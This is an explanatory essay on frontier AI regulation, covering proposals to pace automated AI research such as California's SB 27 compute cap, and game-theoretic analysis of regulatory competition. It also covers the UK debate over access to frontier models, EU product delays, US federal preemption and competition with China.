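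Licensed private evaluators can revise their tests fastest. An organisation approved under California's SB 813 could adopt a better test the week after researchers published it. But evaluators' judgement may depend on who pays them. Lorica compares such firms with the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis and which gave top ratings to many bad ones. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that has long tested how electrical and other products fail. If developers could choose among evaluators, each evaluator would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors. AB 1 would reduce this pressure by having the state assign evaluators to developers.

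All the faster methods give up some democratic control. According to *Legal Considerations*, the difficulty of passing a statute gives it legitimacy and better protection in court. An agency rule at least goes through public comment, but elected officials may never see an evaluator's private test. A small expert body may also depend on AI companies for information and staff.

But industry pressure also affects decisions left to elected legislators. Before passing SB 53, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes both changes to opponents' concerns.

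A legislature could fix the purpose of a definition itself and let an agency move the threshold within a range, such as tenfold in either direction, while keeping the right to veto the change, as in the EU. Under that arrangement, California's Attorney General could already have lowered the threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, but not to 10^23.

### The proposals to slow AI down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They left the definitions and the decision on whether to slow development for later. Governments would eventually have to agree on what counts as automated development and how to detect it.

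Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, as well as before release.
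2. The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.
5. Developers can't train or release a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

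The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

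The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose that the next model needs 180 days of research at the current speed, and that the new model makes research s times faster. If the developer has to wait W days before using it, the research takes

W + (180 − W) / s

days. For a new model that doubles research speed, and one that increases it tenfold, this gives:

| Speed-up | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
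|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Tenfold | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

With a twofold speed-up, Anthropic's 14 days make the research take only 8 percent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take 50 percent longer. With a tenfold speed-up, the 90-day wait makes it take more than five times as long. The calculation ignores training time, but it shows why a wait has the strongest effect in the situation that worries Amodei most. The wait would also apply to a model like D, which its developer never releases.

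Someone would have to decide which models are "significantly more capable" than their predecessors. If the test were a score on a capability index, a developer could release a series of small improvements, each raising the score by less than the limit. The rule could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that completed a wait.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest using perplexity to measure where a model stands against these limits. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Without outside checks, the companies would decide both where a model stood and whether its safeguards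 were adequate.

### What SB 27 would do

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put some of these ideas into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and the legislature has not yet voted on it. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They say it would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay.

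From 1 April 2027, such a company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves blank both the percentage and how long the company must wait before using a new model to automate that research. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter, which would be much faster than any revision described above.

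In 2025 California's legislators would not let the Attorney General adjust a definition, but they are now considering whether an emergency agency should decide how fast the largest AI companies can do research.

A percentage cap has a drawback that a simple calculation brings out. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computing for research, and the state sets the cap at 40 percent. Its research computing falls by a third. But if its total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which total computing capacity recently grew, research computing returns to its old level after

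ln(60/40) / ln(2.6) ≈ 0.42 years

or about five months. A fixed cap therefore sets the company back once, by five months, and the office would have to keep lowering it to slow the company further.

Lifland and colleagues hope that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. They expect the cap to slow research immediately and the wait to matter more once AI does most of the work. They also find several ways around it:

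- A company can do its research with the exempt models below 10^25 FLOP.
- It can choose how to count operations and which chips to assign to research, so that the reported share looks small.
- It can leave the research to a startup that uses its models and then benefit from the results.

Independent verification of the companies' reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues also think the bill may come too late, because they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. Starting the cap in April 2027 is optimistic, since it would require an urgency clause.

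Mowshowitz also supports SB 27 but would not have a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. A second bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the package introduced that day.

| Proposal | What someone has to classify | Who decides |
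|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Automated AI development | Governments, by international agreement |
| Amodei | Companies near the frontier; significantly more capable models; research that improves the next model | Legislators, then the government or licensed testers |
| Altman and Brockman | How far a model exceeds human ability; adequate safeguards | The developers |
| SB 27 | Research computing; material improvements to models or training | Legislators, then the Office of Emergency Services |
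| SB 11 | Self-improving AI | Legislators |

### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. It is easy to make against Amodei because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

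Mowshowitz replies that the two main California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for a small startup, which could carry on as before, but it is less convincing for a company like E, which has billions in investment and no customers. Such a company might use 95 percent of its computing for research, and a 40 percent cap would cut that by more than half. An established rival that already used most of its chips to serve customers might not have to cut anything. The percentage cap in SB 27 could therefore favour incumbents, even if nobody intended it to. Mowshowitz cites an OpenAI employee who likes other parts of the bill but also worries about caps of this kind. A waiting period avoids this flaw because it doesn't depend on how many customers a company has.

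Karpf objects to letting developers set their own limits, as Altman and Brockman propose, but this objection is compatible with a law that a public agency enforces. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, told reporters that companies neglect basic safety practices because none of them is willing to risk falling behind. If Adler is right, a company that slows down alone mainly falls behind its competitors, and a rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage. White reports that Adler urged California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, to make the bill a priority.

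Another objection to slowing development is that it would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as dangers, and the officials applying the rules would have little evidence for weighing one against the other. Opponents also fear that China would catch up. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that a federal law might meet resistance from the White House even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

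Lorica asks who would set the criteria for letting a model work on its successor, and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. Some proposals would first require three to nine months of public use, but Lorica is unconvinced because this may not reveal what a model would do with access to a developer's research tools and training systems. Lorica does accept short delays to complete safety tests as a reasonable compromise. Such a delay is also easier to administer than a cap on research, because the regulator has to check whether the tests are finished but doesn't have to determine which work on every chip counts as research.

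## How the scope of a law interacts with competition between jurisdictions

The fear that China would catch up if California slowed its AI companies is a version of an old worry that a strict rule in one place only sends business elsewhere. How much business can leave depends on what the rule applies to. A company can avoid a state's rule on training models by training its next one in another state, but moving doesn't exempt it from a rule on selling to customers in the state it left.

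### A game with two jurisdictions

Suppose two jurisdictions each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. Strict rules make residents safer, which is worth 3 points to the jurisdiction that adopts them. If only one jurisdiction is strict, business worth m points moves from it to the other, and both lose c points because companies have to follow two rulebooks and pass on the cost. The table gives the points for one jurisdiction, and the other faces the same choices.

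| Situation | Both strict | Strict while the other is lax | Lax while the other is strict | Both lax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business moves easily (m = 5, c = 0) | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 | Both choose lax rules |
| Business mostly stays (m = 1, c = 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both choose strict rules |
| Differences are costly (m = 4, c = 2) | 3 | −3 | 2 | 0 | Both choose the same rules, strict or lax |

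When business moves easily between two jurisdictions, each gains by being lax whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 0 instead of −2 if the other is lax. Both therefore choose to be lax and get 0 points, although they would each have had 3 if both had been strict, and this is called a race to the bottom. The American lawyer William Cary made a similar phrase famous in 1974, when he complained that states, led by Delaware, were weakening shareholder protection to compete for companies' registration fees.

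When most business would stay under strict rules, a jurisdiction does better to adopt them, whatever the other does. When differences between their rules are costly, each jurisdiction does best by matching the other, so the first to legislate can set the standard for both. In general, standards fall if m − c is more than 3, rise if m + c is less than 3, and converge between those limits.

In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described how strict EU rules can raise standards elsewhere. Companies often follow these rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. It must regulate something that can't easily move, such as consumers. And making one version of the product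 must be cheaper for companies than making several.

The theory of a race to the bottom assumes that companies can move without losing their customers, so the size of the market they leave hardly matters. The Brussels effect depends instead on customers staying where they are, in large enough numbers that a company would rather comply than lose them.

Bradford's last condition holds for some AI rules but not others. If a separate European version of a model would cost $300 million, and following the European rule everywhere would cost $100 million in lost sales, the company will make one version. Rules about training data or tests of the weights are likely to spread for this reason, because few developers want to train a frontier model twice. But a developer can switch on a filter or a warning label for one country at little cost, so rules about those may not spread.

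It can be hard to block only some users from an AI service. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic couldn't practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

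### Where a company trains and where it sells

A rule that applies only to training inside a jurisdiction is easy to avoid. Engineers in San Francisco can run a training job on chips in Texas, and people in California can use the finished model as soon as the company releases it. In the game, m is large, because the strict jurisdiction loses the data centre but its residents still get the model.

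If a rule covers everything sold in a jurisdiction, a developer can't avoid it by moving its chips or headquarters. It can only comply or leave the market. A developer that earns $500 million a year in profit there will pay $20 million to comply, but one that earns $10 million may not. This kind of rule therefore works better for a large market than for a small one.

The EU's AI Act covers a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A recital on copyright adds that the provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law regardless of where it trained the model, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules.

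American states can do something similar. California bans the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork its residents eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. New York's frontier law applies to developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, so a Texas developer that serves New Yorkers can't avoid it by staying in Texas.

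SB 27, the California bill that would cap the computing power companies use for research, would be easier to avoid by relocating than a disclosure law would. If the cap reached only research done in California, a company could do the research elsewhere. Legislators could instead make compliance a condition of selling AI to Californians. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to comply, but also a stronger reason to sue, since the pork ruling still allows challenges to state laws that place a heavy burden on trade between states.

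A rule on sales has two gaps too. It doesn't reach a model like D, which only its developer's staff use, unless the developer sells something else in the jurisdiction and the law makes those sales conditional on good conduct across the whole company. It also does little to control open-weight models, because a company can put weights on the internet without having an office, a contract or a paying customer in the jurisdiction. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, and that these will probably spread quickly because of their low cost.

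### The British argument about access

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He considered proposing rules with nobody to regulate as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

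A rough calculation suggests that developers are unlikely to leave Britain over a modest duty, though Reynolds treats it as a small market they could abandon. In July, Todd put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $100 billion a year. If Britain's share of that revenue matched its share of world output, about 3 percent, the two companies would earn $3 billion a year there. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, they would lose $300 million a year by leaving. A set of safety tests costs far less, especially since the companies already run many of them.

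His argument is stronger if the threat is delay. If British law required a 30-day test and developers released their models elsewhere in the meantime, British customers would get every model a month late. At Google's pace in the autumn of 2026, they would usually be about two models behind. That would matter to a bank that needs the newest model to find flaws in its software before criminals do. The US government could also retaliate, since President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The companies' profits in Britain don't reflect the cost of retaliation.

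Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials also fear a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. Developers now give this access voluntarily, but under a new law they might share only what it required, as late as it allowed. The access is useful. For example, the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could get through its hardest hacking test in five hours.

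Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His argument relies on the difference between where AI is trained and where it is sold. The committee accepts that most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But it lists the lack of legal powers to get access to models as one of ten gaps in British policy, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents.

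The record gives Byrne some support. In a 2024 report, another committee of MPs found that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so a law can't have been the reason. Access has since improved, still without a law, which gives Reynolds some support.

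Britain could lose access to frontier models even if it passes no law of its own. The clearest recent case of it losing access is the June order against Anthropic, which was made under American law and lasted less than three weeks. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. In July the House of Commons science committee cited the episode, and later limits on OpenAI's models, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026).

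The government's position is less settled than Reynolds's interview suggests. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A power that ministers use only when they have a reason is less likely than a compulsory test to delay every release, but it gives developers less certainty about what Britain will ask of them.

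### AI products withheld from the EU

The EU is the best place to check whether local rules keep AI products away, since it has more of them than Britain. Companies have delayed or withheld several well-known products there:

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection law (GDPR) |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after Google opened it to 180 countries | GDPR |
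| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | The September 2024 licence gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, chiefly of training data |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived about five months later than in the United States | Digital Markets Act |

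The GDPR governs what companies do with personal data, including the social media posts they use to train AI. The Digital Markets Act makes the largest technology platforms open up to competitors. Apple delayed some AI features in the EU, arguing that the act could force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, saw the delay as an admission that the features would restrict competition.

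None of these cases came from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply only in August 2025. A company that held a product back because it expected those rules would have had little reason to release it a few months later, when they were closer. Companies' stated reasons also deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants a law changed benefits from blaming it for a delay.

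Most of the delays ended within a year. This fits Bradford's theory, which predicts that companies would rather adapt than leave a market of about 450 million people. Llama 3.2 is the exception. Meta gave the weights away, so it had no European sales of the model to lose. The licence still allowed Europeans to use finished products that contained the model.

This evidence also gives Reynolds some support. Britain, which was not subject to the Digital Markets Act, received Apple Intelligence in December 2024, several months before the EU. A local law can delay a product's release. But these laws dealt with personal data and competition, and such laws can require a company to redesign its product. A duty to report incidents or publish a safety framework gives a developer much less reason to hold a product back.

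### Convergence among the American states

New York and Illinois both adopted California's definition of a frontier model. New York dropped its own cost condition and its coverage of distilled models to do so in March 2026, and Maldonado notes that the draft federal bill uses the same language. If a race to the bottom were the main force among American states, New York and Illinois would have tried to attract developers with weaker laws than California's.

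This resembles the game in which differences are costly. A developer applying two definitions would need two sets of legal opinions for every model, and New York would gain little from writing its own definition. California's text became the standard because California legislated first.

New York tightened developers' duties by shortening the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois did so by adding an independent audit. Neither state had much reason to fear that developers would leave, because moving their offices wouldn't free them from these duties while they still served customers in the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Because the think tank usually favours light regulation, its acceptance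 of the core of these laws makes it less politically risky for other states to copy them.

Copying California's definition also spread its mistakes. New York's original law had a clause that might have covered Model B, the small model distilled from a larger one, but now none of the three laws covers it. If New York had kept the clause, other states could have seen whether it covered dangerous models or only burdened harmless ones. Using the same definition in all three laws saves companies money, but legislators learn less about how well other definitions would work.

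### The Great American AI Act

Congress could end the differences among states by preempting their laws, which means replacing them with a national one. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

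DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's frontier provisions borrow heavily from the state laws, including duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Developers would report incidents to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Large developers would also have to hire CAISI-licensed auditors, who would assess them every six months and tell the government about any imminent catastrophic risk. These duties would expire after three years.

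For the same three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. It defines development as what a developer does, or directs others to do, before deployment. It would not affect state laws of general application or rules on what happens after deployment, such as those for companion chatbots.

| State rule | Likely effect of the draft |
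|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Preempted |
| California's rules on internal use | Probably preempted, if "deployment" means release to outsiders |
| AB 1's power to suspend training | Preempted |
| SB 27's cap on research computing | Preempted |
| Reports of incidents after release | Could survive |
| A hiring law that covers model F, the weak model that screens job applicants | Survives |

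California could keep its rules for a model like D, which never leaves the company, if internal use counts as deployment. If it counts as development instead, only the federal government could regulate the model.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argue that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so nobody's protection should depend on where they live. Representative Erin Houchin adds that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the United States fall behind China (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A federal agency could also see classified intelligence and negotiate with other governments, which a state attorney general can't do.

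The complaint about a patchwork is weak for the frontier laws enacted so far, because there are only three and they share a definition. It would be stronger if California passed AB 1, which has a lower compute threshold and a different test of company size. Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge further, and wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

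Supporters of state action reply that the states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress hasn't. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Newsweek that continued state leadership in protection is critical. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), a group of House Democrats objected that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House has also been sceptical, but because it dislikes strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

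Preemption would stop states from undercutting one another, but nobody has found that happening with frontier laws. It would also stop them from outdoing one another, which is how the 72-hour deadline and the audit came about. Congress could keep the benefit of a common definition and still let states outdo one another by setting a minimum standard that they can add to. It could also copy the law on car emissions, which preempts state standards but lets California apply for permission to set stricter ones that other states may then adopt. The weakness of that arrangement is that Congress can later vote to cancel the permissions, as it did with several of California's in 2025.

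The three-year limit makes a mistake easier to correct, since the state laws would normally become enforceable again when the preemption lapsed. But if Congress renewed the preemption and let the federal duties expire, neither level of government would regulate how developers build their models. A bill could prevent this by making the preemption last only as long as the duties.

### Competition with China

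China regulates AI, although Houchin's argument treats it as the lax jurisdiction in the game. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep prohibited political content out of the answers, and if a service could influence public opinion, they must file details of it with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The Chinese government had registered more than 300 such services by the spring of 2025. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

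China's rules apply to local sales, and they are stricter about speech than any American law. They exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the Chinese public, and they don't control what foreigners do with the open weights Chinese companies publish. China deals with risks such as loss of control mostly through a voluntary framework. A Chinese developer therefore faces a much heavier regulatory burden when it launches a chatbot at home than when it trains the model.

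How much an American law would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on what the law requires. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. SB 53 doesn't delay training or release, so it can hardly affect that gap, but a rule that slows research can. If American developers worked at three quarters of their normal speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would make nine months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead would shrink from seven months to four. At that rate, it would disappear 28 months after the slowdown began.

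Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 might gain about a year, which is more than the entire American lead over China. The risk of losing that lead would be a serious objection to the bill if Chinese developers were unaffected, but they would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn partly from American models, by distillation and by studying published methods.

The United States can also slow Chinese developers directly. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases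 to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If the chip rule also slowed Chinese developers to three quarters of their normal speed, the lead in the example would stay at seven months. The United States could then slow its own companies without falling behind. But the chip rule doesn't require it to, and American companies would still be racing one another. The rule's effect may also fade as Chinese companies build more of their own chips or train more efficiently. The Chinese government also has less reason to agree to common limits with a country that is trying to hold it back.

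### Proposals for common rules

Jurisdictions stuck with lax rules could do better by changing their incentives together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips as the incentive. Each country would regulate frontier training at home, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check how well it did so. A country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

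In the game where business moves easily, suppose a lax jurisdiction loses chips worth 3 points when the other is strict. It then gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 it would get by being strict too, so neither gains by relaxing its rules when both are strict. But if both start out lax, a jurisdiction that becomes strict alone still gets −2. Countries therefore have to adopt strict rules at about the same time, or a group of them has to be large enough to start without the rest.

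Belfield thinks the plan is feasible because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in producing advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates, controlling chips will be far more effective at limiting the next frontier model than at stopping others from matching the last one. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

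Current diplomacy is less ambitious. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, hoping that Trump's losses in the midterm elections had made an agreement more likely. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with the new Congress but warned that it would take time. Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

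Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants it to use the position to seek a global convention on AI safety. The committee is collecting evidence on how to do so. An agreement among the G20 would include both the United States and China, so it could answer Reynolds's objection that no country can act alone. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister tells Byrne that he sees a "new conversation about AI" beginning. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute reporting evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models.

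Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. Through that board, national regulators and central banks agree on standards and review how well members apply them, but the board can't force anyone to comply. A similar body for AI could agree on what counts as a frontier model or a reportable incident much faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Common definitions would lower the cost of following several countries' rules. Countries would still be tempted to regulate loosely where companies can easily move, so limits on training would still need something like Belfield's condition on chips.
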